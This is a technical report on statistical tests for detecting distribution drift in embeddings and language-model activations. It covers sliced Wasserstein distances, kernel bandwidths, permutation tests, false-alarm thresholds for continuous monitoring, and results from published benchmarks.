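The test's result also depends on the random split of the data. Hu and Lin recommend combining the p-values from 5 to 10 random splits, which can increase power considerably, although the gain is small after the first five. They found that splitting the data into equal halves worked best overall. On DNA measurements for 207 genes from 511 lower-grade and 150 high-grade brain tumours, they obtained a p-value below 0.001. This was an easy case, since the means of many genes differed clearly between the two groups.

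### What reweighting random slices can recover

Reweighting is meant to make random directions more useful without a full search. Tran and colleagues consider data that lie in a k-dimensional subspace. They call a slice informative if a large part of its direction θ lies in that subspace, and measure this by the length ‖Uᵀθ‖, where the columns of U form an orthonormal basis for the subspace. To make all slices equally informative, they divide each slice's W_p^p by ‖Uᵀθ‖^p.

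With k = 50 and d = 4,096, the typical length is about 0.11, so reweighting multiplies a typical slice's distance by about nine. On average, this multiplies the ordinary sliced distance by a constant, which doesn't change the result of a permutation test.

Reweighting can therefore correct for the part of each direction that lies outside the subspace, but it doesn't identify which direction within the subspace separates the windows. In Tran and colleagues' experiments on tasks such as colour transfer and image generation, the ordinary sliced distance with a well-chosen learning rate often matched more complex versions. These results don't show that it matches them as a test statistic.

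Some more complex versions give more weight to slices with larger distances. Others draw directions close to the differences between random pairs of vectors, one from each window. Both favour directions that separate the windows, but they use the window labels, so a permutation test must recalculate the weights or directions for every shuffle. Weighting also can't recover a signal that none of the slices contain.

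### How bandwidth affects kernel tests

A Gaussian kernel effectively blurs both distributions before comparing them, and the bandwidth h sets the amount of blur. If h is much larger than the change, the blur hides it. If h is too small, almost no two vectors count as similar, and the comparison depends on a few chance pairs. A bandwidth that works for one change can therefore miss another. Ramdas and colleagues found that large bandwidths work well for mean shifts in normal data, but detecting a small cluster requires a small bandwidth.

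Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, explains why simple summaries such as means and covariances miss small clusters. These summaries compare averages of polynomials in the coordinates. For data scaled to a fixed range, isolating a feature of radius ε that contains a fraction f of the vectors takes a polynomial of degree at least

log(1/f)/(2ε).

For a cluster with 4% of the vectors and a radius of 0.1, the polynomial's degree must be at least 17, while means and covariances use degrees 1 and 2. The bound doesn't apply to kernel tests, because a Gaussian function isn't a polynomial. Kaleche's calculations suggest that Gaussian functions as wide as the feature are nearly the most efficient way to find it, so the bandwidth should be about ε.

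Kaleche tested MMD on text embeddings with 384 or 1,024 coordinates, reduced to roughly their intrinsic dimension (about nine) and divided into windows of 200. In one test, Kaleche made the texts less diverse, then restored the embeddings' original mean and covariance exactly. MMD had an AUC of only 0.60 when the median rule set the bandwidth, but 1.00 when the bandwidth was a quarter of the median distance or less.

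In another experiment, Kaleche replaced a small part of each window with a compact cluster of known radius and tried 24 bandwidths. Across 26 runs with two embedding models and two text collections, the median best bandwidth was 1.12 times the cluster's radius. The middle half of the runs fell between 1.01 and 1.52 times the radius, but the full range was 0.65 to 4.07. Performance often peaked at two bandwidths, one near the cluster's radius and one near the typical distance between vectors, and random variation determined which peak was higher.

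An operator rarely knows the size of a future cluster. Kaleche estimated it by comparing changed windows with healthy ones, so the method needs examples of the change. The estimates were also 1.6 to 3 times too large, and Kaleche halved them before using them as bandwidths. Calculating MMD at several bandwidths and using the largest standardised value is more practical. The monitor must repeat both steps for every shuffle, as it must with a search over directions.

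A small cluster is particularly hard to detect from slices, because projection can place distant vectors on top of each other. If 4% of the current vectors come from a new cluster, the distribution functions of the two slices differ by at most 0.04 along any direction. With 200 vectors per window, the gap must exceed about 0.14 for a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to reject at the 5% level. Lowering that threshold to 0.04 takes about 2,300 vectors per window. But in the full space, the cluster's eight vectors form 28 unusually close pairs, which MMD with a small bandwidth can detect if close pairs are otherwise rare. A cluster far from all other vectors is easier to detect from slices, especially with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far vectors have moved.

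Kaleche also found a faster alternative to MMD that needs no bandwidth. It applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the vectors' distances from the centre of the data, adjusted for covariance. On the change that preserved the mean and covariance, both this test and MMD with a suitable bandwidth detected every altered window at a 1% false positive rate. The distance test took 0.15 milliseconds per window, compared with 1.01 for MMD. When Kaleche optimised a change to evade several simpler statistics, MMD still had an AUC of 1.00, while the distance test's AUC fell slightly to 0.95. Kaleche also tried to evade MMD and failed, but used only one optimiser with a limited budget.

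### Choosing a statistic

Random directions need no training data and favour no direction in advance. Tran and Schreuder found that their sliced test detected various kinds of change without tuning, although MMD did better on a sparse mean shift. But in high dimensions, an average over random slices responds mainly to changes in the mean and total variance.

Learned directions can detect sparse changes, and changes confined to a few directions, with far less data than random ones. If the monitor learns new directions for each comparison, it uses part of the current window's data to do so, which delays the alarm. If it learns them from an earlier incident, each comparison takes little compute, but the monitor may miss a different change. For example, a direction learned from a shift from English to Thai may not respond to a change of topic. An operator can run a learned test alongside a random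 one and give each half of the allowed false positive rate.

| Change | Suitable statistic | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse mean shift | Squared difference between means, or MMD with a large bandwidth | Many coordinates move a little. An average over many random slices is also effective. |
| Shift in one direction | A sparse learned direction, or separate tests of each coordinate | The shift affects few coordinates. Otherwise, the squared difference between means is usually better. |
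| Covariance change | Projected Wasserstein distance, with a sparsity penalty if d is large | The change affects few directions. Random slices can detect a large change in total variance. |
| Small new cluster | MMD with several bandwidths, including some close to the cluster's likely radius | Vectors in the cluster are closer together than ordinary vectors. |

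## How should the alarm threshold be set when monitoring continuously?

The operator should decide how often the monitor may raise a false alarm, then choose a threshold that gives this rate when the whole monitor runs on unchanged traffic. A threshold set for a single test gives far too many false alarms when the monitor repeats the test every hour. Such a threshold can also be wrong because conversations, overlapping windows and daily cycles make the readings depend on each other.

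### Counting the false alarms

Suppose a monitor tests each of a model's 32 layers every hour with a false positive rate of 5%. It runs 768 tests a day, so it raises about 38 false alarms a day when nothing has changed.

To average one false alarm in 30 days, over 23,040 tests, the operator has to set the false positive rate for each test to 1/23,040, or about 0.00004. A permutation test counts the original division of the data along with the shuffled ones, so with B shuffles its p-value can't fall below 1/(B + 1). The monitor needs at least 23,039 shuffles per test to reach this threshold, and with 1,000 it could never raise an alarm, however large the change.

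The extra computation is small. Testing all 32 layers with 100 directions and windows of 1,000 vectors takes about 170 billion operations if the pooled readings are sorted only once, as in Tran and Schreuder's method. A model with eight billion parameters performs about as many operations to process 22 tokens. The loss of sensitivity matters more. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, detecting a shift of one standard deviation by averaging over all directions took 460 vectors per window, but it takes about 900 at the stricter level.

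If the tests are independent, an average of one false alarm a month means a 63% chance of at least one in any given month. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false alarm by dividing the allowed chance equally among the tests. Limiting it to 5% over the month requires a level of about 0.000002 per test and at least 460,799 shuffles. The correction is valid for any dependence between the tests, but it is stricter than necessary when they are closely related. Tests on neighbouring layers usually are, because each layer adds its result to the same residual stream.

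A better option is to combine the layers into one test. The monitor applies the same shuffle to all 32 layers, divides each layer's statistic by its typical size across the shuffles, and keeps the largest result. Comparing the maximum from the original data with those from the shuffles gives one p-value per hour that accounts for the correlation between layers. A month contains 720 of these tests, so limiting expected false alarms to one per month requires a level of 1/720 and only 719 shuffles per test.

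### Shuffling whole conversations

These counts assume that each test has its stated false positive rate, but a test that shuffles dependent readings individually does not. Suppose each window holds 20 conversations of 50 tokens, and readings from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the window's mean is then 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times what it would be for 1,000 independent tokens. Shuffling individual tokens breaks up the conversations and hides this extra variance, so a test of the difference between means at a nominal 5% would raise a false alarm about 42% of the time.

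To avoid this, the monitor can shuffle whole conversations.

1. It projects every token and records which conversation it came from. If some users hold many similar conversations, it groups the tokens by user instead.
2. It gives each conversation the same total weight, so that one very long conversation can't dominate the window.
3. It runs the usual permutation test on the conversations, so all the tokens in a conversation move together.

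The number of conversations now limits how small the p-value can be. With nine in each window, there are 48,620 ways to divide the 18 conversations into two equal groups. Swapping the two groups leaves the distance unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/48,620, or about 0.000041. This is just low enough for the strict level above, but eight conversations per window would be too few.

### Overlapping windows

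To respond quickly, a monitor may run a new test after every vector, using the latest W vectors as its current window. Consecutive windows then share all but one of their vectors. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2023) explains why the usual threshold is wrong here. If the first test raises no alarm, the second is also unlikely to, because it uses almost the same data. Readings that exceed the threshold come in bursts, with long gaps between bursts. In the paper's experiments, the rate of false detections was orders of magnitude below the nominal rate, which means that the monitor is less sensitive than the operator intended.

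*Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) sets thresholds to achieve a chosen expected run time, the average number of steps before a false alarm. For an expected run time of 1/α, each step should have a probability α of raising a false alarm if no earlier step has raised one. The method finds the thresholds by simulation.

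1. It randomly divides the trusted data into a reference window and a short stream of 2W − 1 vectors.
2. It slides the current window along the stream, computing the statistic at each step, and repeats the process for thousands of random divisions.
3. It sets the first threshold so that a fraction α of the simulated streams exceed it, and discards those streams.
4. It sets the second threshold using only the remaining streams, and continues in the same way.

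Only the first W thresholds differ. After that, the data in the window have always been through the same number of earlier tests, so the threshold stays constant.

With 1,000 trusted vectors, windows of 25 and target run times between 128 and 1,024 steps, the average run time was within about 1% of the target. Two earlier methods typically missed it by 15–25%. Cobb and colleagues also tested tissue scans from three hospitals, using a neural network to compress each scan to 32 numbers. For a target of 5,000 steps, the average run time was 4,949. When the scans started coming from a fourth hospital, the detector raised an alarm after an average of 53 steps.

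These experiments used MMD and a distance between densities, but the method works with any two-sample statistic, including the sliced Wasserstein distance. The method assumes that the trusted vectors are independent, so for a language model, each step could be a conversation instead of a token.

### Daily and weekly cycles

Some changes are real but expected. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a model that classifies pictures of animals. Its reference window contains both daytime and night-time pictures, so any batch taken at night has a different distribution from the reference window. A sensitive test would raise an alarm every night, making unexpected changes hard to notice. A language model's traffic could behave similarly if office workers use it on weekdays and students use it in the evenings.

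One recommendation is to condition on context, so that a difference counts only if a known variable, such as the time of day, can't explain it. A simple way to do this is to compare conversations from 3 a.m. on a Tuesday with those from 3 a.m. on previous Tuesdays, and to shuffle conversations only within the same hour of the week.

Conversations on the same day may still resemble each other, for example because of a news story. Shuffling whole days would account for this, but it leaves few possible shuffles. If the monitor compares two weeks by swapping Monday with Monday, Tuesday with Tuesday and so on, there are only 2⁷ = 128 arrangements. The smallest possible p-value is then 2/128, or about 0.016, which is far too high for continuous monitoring.

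The operator can instead set the threshold by replaying the monitor on a past period when nothing important changed, with the same layers, windows and schedule as the live monitor. The operator raises the threshold until the replay gives an acceptable number of alarms. This accounts for correlated layers, overlapping windows and regular cycles without a separate correction for each. A replay can also show how often a fixed threshold, such as the one used by the online retailer Trendyol, would raise false alarms.

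The main limitation is the amount of history. If the threshold gives three alarms in three months, the data are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 a month. The operator must also exclude known incidents and model updates from this history, or the threshold will be too high for similar events to trigger an alarm in future.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A small, lasting drift may never push a single window over a strict threshold. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive windows. *Model-Free Change Point Detection for Mixing Processes* (2023) describes a version for data whose dependence fades over time. It divides the stream into separate blocks and calculates the MMD between each block and a fixed reference sample. If D_i is the distance for block i, the chart's value after block t is

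S_t = max over s ≤ t of Σ (D_i − Δ), summing from i = s to t.

The allowance Δ should be slightly larger than the typical distance when nothing has changed, so that the sum tends to fall in that case. Taking the maximum over s starts the sum at whichever block makes it largest. A sliced distance could replace MMD.

For example, suppose unchanged blocks give distances of about 0.10, the allowance is 0.12 and the alarm level is 0.10. A drift that raises the distance to 0.14 adds 0.02 to the chart's sum with each block, so the chart raises an alarm after five blocks. A test of single blocks with a threshold of 0.20 would probably miss this drift. But if the drift raises the distance only to 0.11, each block still lowers the sum on average, and the chart is unlikely to detect it. The operator can choose the alarm level by replaying past traffic, as for any other statistic.

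### Limit theorems and the bootstrap

In principle, a formula for the statistic's distribution in large samples could replace shuffling. Xu and Huang prove a central limit theorem for the sliced Wasserstein distance of order one between a sample and the distribution that produced it. It holds for independent vectors exactly when

∫₀^∞ √P(‖X‖ > t) dt < ∞.

This condition is slightly stricter than requiring a finite variance. The result for the max-sliced distance requires a finite moment of some order above four. Recorded activations satisfy both conditions because they are bounded. But the limiting distribution depends on the data, so the monitor would have to estimate how the distribution functions of all the slices vary together and then simulate from that estimate. This is harder than shuffling.

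The bootstrap avoids these calculations by resampling the observed vectors, but the usual version fails when the two distributions are equal, the case that determines the threshold. *Minimax Confidence Intervals for the Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (2019) shows that the usual version works for the sliced distance if the distributions differ and their projections have densities.

For example, suppose two windows have the same true mean, but their observed means differ by 0.1. Resampling each window separately produces differences centred on 0.1, which show how the estimate would vary if the true difference were 0.1. The threshold should instead reflect how the estimate varies when the true difference is 0.

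One remedy is to resample fewer vectors than the window contains. *Inference for Empirical Wasserstein Distances on Finite Spaces* (2016) proves that this works for the ordinary Wasserstein distance when the data can take only finitely many values. As the window grows, the number resampled must also grow, but its share of the window must shrink toward zero. *Inference for Projection-Based Wasserstein Distances on Finite Spaces* (Okano and Imaizumi, 2022) extends the result to sliced distances and derives their limiting distributions. In simulations with 49 possible points in two dimensions, the limit was already accurate with 50 samples per window when the distributions were equal, and with 1,000 when they differed. Activations have far more possible values, and the theory gives no rule for what fraction of a given window to resample.

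Another remedy is to resample both windows from the pooled data, which makes the simulated distributions equal. This bootstrap resembles a permutation test but lacks its exact control of the false positive rate. Bootstrapping is more useful after an alarm, when it can give a confidence interval for the size of the drift.

### A detector with an adaptive threshold

*High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability* (Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) proposes SWCPD, a detector that adjusts its threshold as data arrive.

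1. It splits the latest w vectors into two halves. The older half is the reference window and the newer half is the current window.
2. It draws L new random directions and calculates the squared order-two Wasserstein distance along each one.
3. It adds the average of these L distances to a running total.
4. It fits a Gamma distribution to the L distances. The shape parameter is their squared mean divided by their variance, and the rate parameter is their mean divided by their variance. It then averages each parameter over recent steps.
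5. It sets a limit for the next total, equal to the current total plus the value that the fitted distribution exceeds with probability q. If the next total is above the limit, it raises an alarm.

The Gamma distribution arises when only the mean changes. If the mean moves by a vector δ, the squared distance along a direction θ is (θ · δ)². As before, θ · δ is approximately normal over random directions, with variance |δ|²/d, so its square approximately follows a Gamma distribution with shape 1/2. When variances also change, the exact limit is more complicated, and the Gamma distribution is only an approximation to it.

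This argument is about how distances vary between directions at one step, but the false positive rate depends on how much their average varies from one step to the next. With a shape of 1/2 and q = 0.05, the limit is 3.84 times the recent mean. If the stream hasn't changed, the new average may still exceed this limit much more or much less often than 5% of the time. Jacob and colleagues state that their threshold is an adaptive rule without a guaranteed false positive rate. They note that small windows, a limited number of directions and overlapping data can all affect that rate.

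Unlike a CUSUM chart, the detector doesn't build up evidence of a small drift over many steps, because the earlier running total appears on both sides of the comparison in step 5 and cancels out.

Jacob and colleagues measured false alarms by running the detector on streams of handwritten images that all showed the same digit. With q = 0.05 or less, it raised essentially no false alarms. If q were the actual rate, about five steps in every 100 would have exceeded the limit at q = 0.05. The rule was therefore conservative on these images, but it could behave differently on other data.

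They then compared it with other methods on four sources of real data:

- **MNIST.** Fifteen sequences of handwritten digits switched to a different digit every 200 images.
- **HAR.** Smartphone sensors recorded people's activities, with 561 features per reading.
- **HASC.** Phones recorded 12 measurements during 25 sessions of movement. Eight sessions contained no change.
- **Occupancy.** A single sequence recorded the temperature, humidity, light and carbon dioxide in an office.

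The table compares SWCPD with DeepCLF, which trains a neural network to tell two windows apart. For the AUC, a detection is correct if it falls within a set margin of the true change. Delays are measured in number of readings, and false alarms are given as the average number per sequence.

| Data | AUC, SWCPD | AUC, DeepCLF | Delay, SWCPD | Delay, DeepCLF | False alarms, SWCPD | False alarms, DeepCLF |
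|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.97 | 0.93 | 11.8 | 6.5 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| HAR | 0.85 | 0.80 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| HASC | 0.87 | 0.85 | 39 | 454 | 0.09 | 1.3 |
| Occupancy | 0.59 | 0.33 | 52 | 96 | 4 | 8 |

SWCPD raised fewer false alarms on all four datasets, but it was slower on two of them and missed some changes. On HAR, it scored 0.56 for how well it recovered the stretches between changes, compared with 0.66 for DeepCLF and 0.82 for a kernel method that uses the whole sequence at once. Its settings varied between datasets, with windows of 20 to 500 readings, and its MNIST results were sensitive to the window length. None of the datasets contained language model activations.

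On MNIST, increasing the number of directions from 100 to 5,000 raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.97 and the time per run from 1.0 to 6.2 seconds. A method based on the full Wasserstein distance took 425 seconds and had an AUC of 0.95.

The detector can also suggest which features changed. It averages each feature's absolute weight across the directions with the largest distances, selects the feature with the highest average, and replaces that feature's current values with its reference mean. It repeats this process with new directions until the remaining difference between the means is no larger than sampling noise would produce.

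In a test with 50 features, 10 of which had shifted, the procedure identified 68% of the shifted features when the shifts were small and 95% when they were large. After Jacob and colleagues removed the features it selected, a separate detector no longer found a change. They describe the output as a contrast between the two windows and don't claim that it identifies the cause. For activations, the output would be a list of coordinates that the operator would still have to interpret.

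### Fixed or new directions?

SWCPD draws new directions at every step, so its blind spots don't stay the same. *Sketching for Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Cao, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) analyses both fixed and changing directions for mean shifts in normally distributed data. A fixed set of L directions covers at most L dimensions, however long the monitor runs. New directions at each step together cover all d dimensions after d/L steps. With 4,096 coordinates and 100 directions, this takes 41 steps. Cao and colleagues point out that a monitor usually needs to detect a change before then.

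Drawing new directions helps most when L is small. With L = 100, the average squared projection of a given shift varies by about 14% from one random set of directions to another, so an unlucky set reduces sensitivity only slightly. With L = 1, it varies by 141%, and a monitor that keeps an unlucky direction could miss the change for a very long time.

Redrawing the directions requires the monitor to keep the full reference vectors instead of the much smaller table of projections, because old projections can't be used with new directions. It also makes the statistic vary more from hour to hour, so charts are harder to read. A reasonable compromise is to use at least 100 fixed directions and replace them on a schedule, such as once a month.

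The operator should choose the random seed before looking at the data. Someone who tries 20 seeds with one direction each and reports only the smallest p-value has about a 64% chance of a false alarm at the 5% level. If several seeds are necessary, the operator should average their statistics and compute the same average for every shuffle.

### Fixed or moving reference window?

The reference window in SWCPD moves with the stream, so the method can miss slow drift. Suppose the mean activation moves by 0.01 standard deviations an hour. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, detecting the difference between neighbouring hours at a 5% false positive rate would take about 4.6 million vectors per window. After 100 hours, the mean would be one standard deviation away from a fixed reference, and 460 vectors would be enough. An adaptive threshold can make the problem worse, because it rises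 if the distances between neighbouring windows gradually increase.

A fixed reference keeps raising alarms about the same harmless shift once users' habits have permanently changed. Any random peculiarity of the reference sample also affects every later test, so the reference should be much larger than the current window. Cobb and colleagues account for the remaining variation by including the random choice of reference window in their simulation.

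Hinder and colleagues describe a third option, a growing window that keeps its starting point and adds new data. This gives a larger sample but gradually mixes drifted data into the reference. They also warn that badly placed windows can hide a change by averaging over it. If traffic alternates between two groups of users every six hours, neighbouring 12-hour windows each contain both groups equally, so comparing them shows no change. They cite theoretical work suggesting that this is rarely a problem in practice, but it is worth checking for if traffic has regular cycles.

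An operator who wants to detect both sudden and slow changes can run two tests, one against the previous day or week and one against a fixed reference, and set the thresholds so that each test produces half of the acceptable false alarms. The fixed reference should change only after someone has reviewed the new traffic or approved a new version of the model. If the monitor updated it automatically after every period without an alarm, slow drift could enter the reference undetected.

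## How well have these statistics detected drift in practice?

In published tests on images and tables, random projections detected large drifts about as well as other general-purpose methods but often missed small ones. On images, the outputs of a trained classifier worked better. Nobody appears to have published a test of a sliced distance on drift in a language model's hidden states (the activations of its internal layers), so the evidence for that use is indirect.

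### Shifts in images

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) set the standard early benchmark in *Failing Loudly*. They used two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits of 784 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 3,072 numbers each). They altered the test sets in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating the images, removing examples of one class, or adding adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. Most of these shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. Each detector received between 10 and 10,000 test images and had a nominal false positive rate of 5%.

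Every method turned an image into a vector. Random projections, principal components and autoencoders (networks that compress their input) each produced 32 numbers, while the classifier produced a probability for each of ten classes. The researchers then applied either a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test to each coordinate, with a Bonferroni correction, or a single MMD test to the whole vector. The table shows the share of shifts that each combination detected. The researchers used MMD on at most 1,000 images because of the computation it requires.

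| Representation | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 | KS, 10,000 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Principal components | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Sparse random projections | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Trained autoencoder | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Classifier outputs | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

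With 100 images, KS tests on random projections detected the fewest shifts. With 1,000, they did as well as those on raw pixels and principal components, but tests on classifier outputs did better at every sample size. The untrained autoencoder, also a random map but a nonlinear one, did at least as well as the trained one with 1,000 images or more. So random features can work well on images, but linear ones were not the best choice here.

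Detection depended more on the size of the shift than on the representation. The KS tests on classifier outputs for 1,000 images detected 97% of large image transformations but only 10% of the weakest noise shifts.

These results don't directly measure how well the sliced Wasserstein distance performs. The KS procedure raises an alarm if any of the 32 projections differs enough, whereas the sliced distance averages over directions.

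Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reran part of the benchmark to check their own software. Their results for raw pixels and MMD were close to the originals, but random projections with 1,000 images detected about 41% of shifts, compared with 55% in the original. They could not fully explain the difference.

Noise was particularly hard to detect from random projections. When it affected every image, the median p-value of the pixel-by-pixel test fell below 5% with 50 images. For random projections, the median was still 7.1% with 1,000 images and fell below 5% only with 10,000. A likely reason is that some pixels, such as those at the edges of MNIST images, are almost always black. Noise is obvious in such a pixel, but a projection mixes that pixel with others that vary a lot.

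### Which shifts were harmful?

Rabanser and colleagues also proposed a way to judge whether a shift damages the model.

1. Train a second classifier to distinguish trusted images from current ones.
2. Select the current images that this classifier identifies most confidently.
3. Obtain correct labels for these images from a person or another reliable source.
4. Compare the labels with the monitored model's answers. Low accuracy suggests that the shift is harmful.

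In experiments, this procedure separated harmful shifts from harmless ones. A good estimate of the model's accuracy required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample.

Some shifts were easy to detect but harmless. In a dataset of objects photographed on a turntable, the reference images covered one half of the rotation and the current images covered the other. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall.

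The tests even found a shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, which many researchers treat as samples from the same distribution. The digit 6 leaned slightly further to the right in the training set. A separate comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which shows that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the shift was harmless.

### Injected drift at Trendyol

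Pullu and colleagues then tested drift detectors on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. The table feeds the company's live recommendation system, and each row describes a collection of products. Of 158 numeric columns, 148 contained only zeros. The other ten held three identifiers, the collection's size and six measures of its similarity to the item used to build it.

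The table had no suitable record of outcomes, so the researchers added a synthetic label, which brought the test vector to 11 dimensions. Initially, the label was 1 if the collection had any visual similarity to its original item, which was true of 22% of rows. To inject drift, they labeled some rows by a textual similarity rule instead, which 45% of rows satisfied. The other ten columns stayed the same.

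They injected strong and weak versions of four kinds of drift: a sudden change, two gradual transitions with different shapes, and a temporary change. Once strong drift was fully active, it flipped about 26% of labels and raised the share of positive labels from 22% to 32%. Weak drift flipped about 1.4% of labels and raised the positive share by roughly half a percentage point.

The researchers divided the table into 50 buckets of about 2.75 million rows and compared each with a fixed reference of 100,000 rows. The first 29 buckets contained no injected drift. For the sliced Wasserstein distance, they used 25 random directions instead of the 100 used in the image benchmark, to save time, and summarised each slice with 100 quantiles. For MMD, they used 200 random Fourier features.

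The table gives averages over the four kinds of drift. The correlations compare each statistic with the amount of drift injected into each bucket.

| Result | MMD with random features | Sliced Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, strong drift | 0.940 | 0.819 |
| Changed buckets detected, strong drift | 80.4% | 82.7% |
| False positive rate, strong-drift scenarios | 3.2% | About 10% |
| Correlation, weak drift | −0.09 | 0.03 |
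| Changed buckets detected, weak drift | 0% | 14% |
| Median time per bucket | 2.7 seconds | 5.5 seconds |

Both statistics tracked strong drift, but neither gave useful warning of weak drift. The sliced distance's 14% detection rate for weak drift is little better than its false positive rate of about 10%.

### Unequal thresholds

MMD had a much lower false positive rate than the sliced distance, but the comparison is unequal because their thresholds were set differently. The researchers set the MMD threshold from the 29 unchanged buckets of one scenario, then used some of the same buckets to measure its false positive rate. They left the sliced distance at its default threshold of 0.05.

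The false alarm rates are also estimated from very few buckets. In most scenarios, MMD raised one false alarm in 29 buckets and the sliced distance raised three. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.6% to 17% for MMD and 4% to 26% for the sliced distance. The scenarios all use the same table, so averaging over them adds little independent evidence.

MMD's single false alarm apparently came from the same bucket each time. That bucket was unusual, with collections 19% larger on average and similarity scores 11–13% lower. A deployed monitor should probably flag such a bucket, even though the researchers hadn't injected any drift into it.

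The correlations are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on a threshold. They favour MMD, but each scenario ran only once and the two methods' uncertainty intervals overlap. The study therefore gives moderate evidence that MMD tracked this drift better, and weak evidence that it would raise fewer false alarms if both methods' thresholds were set the same way.

A rough calculation suggests why the default threshold detected strong drift but not weak drift. The researchers scaled every column to have a standard deviation of 1 in the reference data. Strong drift moves the mean of the scaled label by about 0.25. Along a random direction in 11 dimensions, this shift averages about 0.06, just above the threshold of 0.05. Weak drift moves the average slice by only about 0.003, which is less than the 0.004 or so that sampling noise alone would contribute if the slices were normally distributed.

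In the image benchmark, the same default raised false alarms in 50–100% of comparisons with no shift, depending on the sample size. Small samples partly explain this, because two samples of 1,000 from the same standard normal distribution are about 0.058 apart on average. MMD with a permutation test had a false positive rate compatible with 5%.

However, a permutation test might not have solved the problem at Trendyol, because with millions of rows it can detect natural differences between buckets that are too small to matter. A threshold based on past unchanged buckets, like the one for MMD, accounts for those differences.

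### Why the other tests failed

Pullu and colleagues also applied a KS test to each column. It raised an alarm for every bucket, with or without drift, and its correlation with the injected drift was −0.09.

The main cause was two columns of identifiers, with about 5.9 million and 183,000 distinct values. To limit computing time, the test compared the first 10,000 rows of the reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each bucket. These rows contained systematically different identifiers, which produced a KS gap of about 0.20 regardless of drift, compared with about 0.06 for the label, which carried the real signal. Pullu and colleagues did not establish whether removing the identifiers or sampling rows at random would have fixed the test.

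KS tests on 64 random projections had the same problem. Every direction gives some weight to the identifiers, and at these sample sizes a gap of only about 0.024 in any projection raises an alarm. The correlation was 0.11. Exact MMD, calculated on 3,000 rows at a time, had a false positive rate of 98%. The researchers suspect that recalculating its bandwidth for each bucket contributed to this.

On smaller synthetic streams with two to nine coordinates, the projection and kernel tests each detected every change, while separate KS tests missed all the changes in two of the five groups of streams. So the failures on Trendyol's table came largely from how the researchers sampled and prepared the data.

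The running times also reflect different amounts of data. The KS tests took 0.07 seconds per bucket on separate columns and 0.63 seconds on projections, but used only 20,000 rows. Exact MMD took 36 seconds on 3,000 rows. The sliced distance and the random-feature version of MMD processed all 2.75 million rows on a cluster of up to 16 machines.

We can learn little about activations from data with only eleven dimensions. The monitor uses 25 directions, more than the number of dimensions, so most changes will show up along at least one. In a vector of 4,096 scaled coordinates, the same strong change in one label would move the average slice by only about 0.003, which is as small as the weak drift that the sliced distance failed to detect at Trendyol.

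### A few anomalies or a new mixture?

Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, tested a wider range of data, using seven public datasets that included network traffic, medical images and spacecraft readings. The data had between 3 and 64 dimensions, still far fewer than activations have. Each window held up to 500 points, and the sliced Wasserstein distance used 128 directions.

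In some windows, Asadi replaced a fraction of the ordinary points with known anomalies. In others, all the points were ordinary but the proportions of different groups changed. The table shows the AUC for each type of change, averaged over the seven datasets.

| Change | Sliced Wasserstein | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 10% anomalies | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 2% anomalies | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Different proportions of ordinary points | 0.91 | 1.00 |

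The sliced distance probably did better with 2% anomalies because it responds more strongly than MMD to extreme values, and many of the anomalies lay far from the ordinary data. Changing the proportions produces no extreme values, so the sliced distance loses this advantage. On the spacecraft data, its AUC for that change was only 0.66.

Asadi's own method did better on sparse anomalies, with an average AUC of 0.86 with 2% anomalies. It describes ordinary data as a mixture of normal distributions and measures the share of points that lie too far from all of them. But it could not detect changes in the proportions of familiar groups when every point still belonged to one of them. An operator who wants to detect both kinds of change would need to run two monitors.

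### Monitoring a network's internal representations

Classifier outputs did well in the image benchmark, but they discard much of what the network computes. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) instead used activations from a layer inside the classifier. The method multiplies each activation by the weights that connect it to the next layer, then averages the results over the training images in each class. It computes the same products for a new image and measures their distance from each class average, which gives one number per class. KS tests on these numbers detected changes in image quality and appearance better than tests on the classifier's outputs, often by a wide margin. The method takes its reference points from the training data, whereas random projections are chosen without using the data or the task.

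DriftLens, an alternative to random projections, compares deep representations using only their means and covariances (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2025, *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*).

1. Record embeddings of the training data and reduce them to about 150 principal components.
2. Store their mean μ₁ and covariance matrix Σ₁.
3. Reduce each new window in the same way and calculate its mean μ₂ and covariance Σ₂.
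4. Calculate |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂)).
5. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

The formula in step 4 is the squared Wasserstein distance of order two between normal distributions with those means and covariances. Treating the embeddings as normally distributed avoids the slow convergence of the general Wasserstein distance. The formula can also detect changes in correlation that an average over random slices would mostly hide. However, it cannot detect changes that leave the mean and covariance the same, and it can miss changes in the discarded components.

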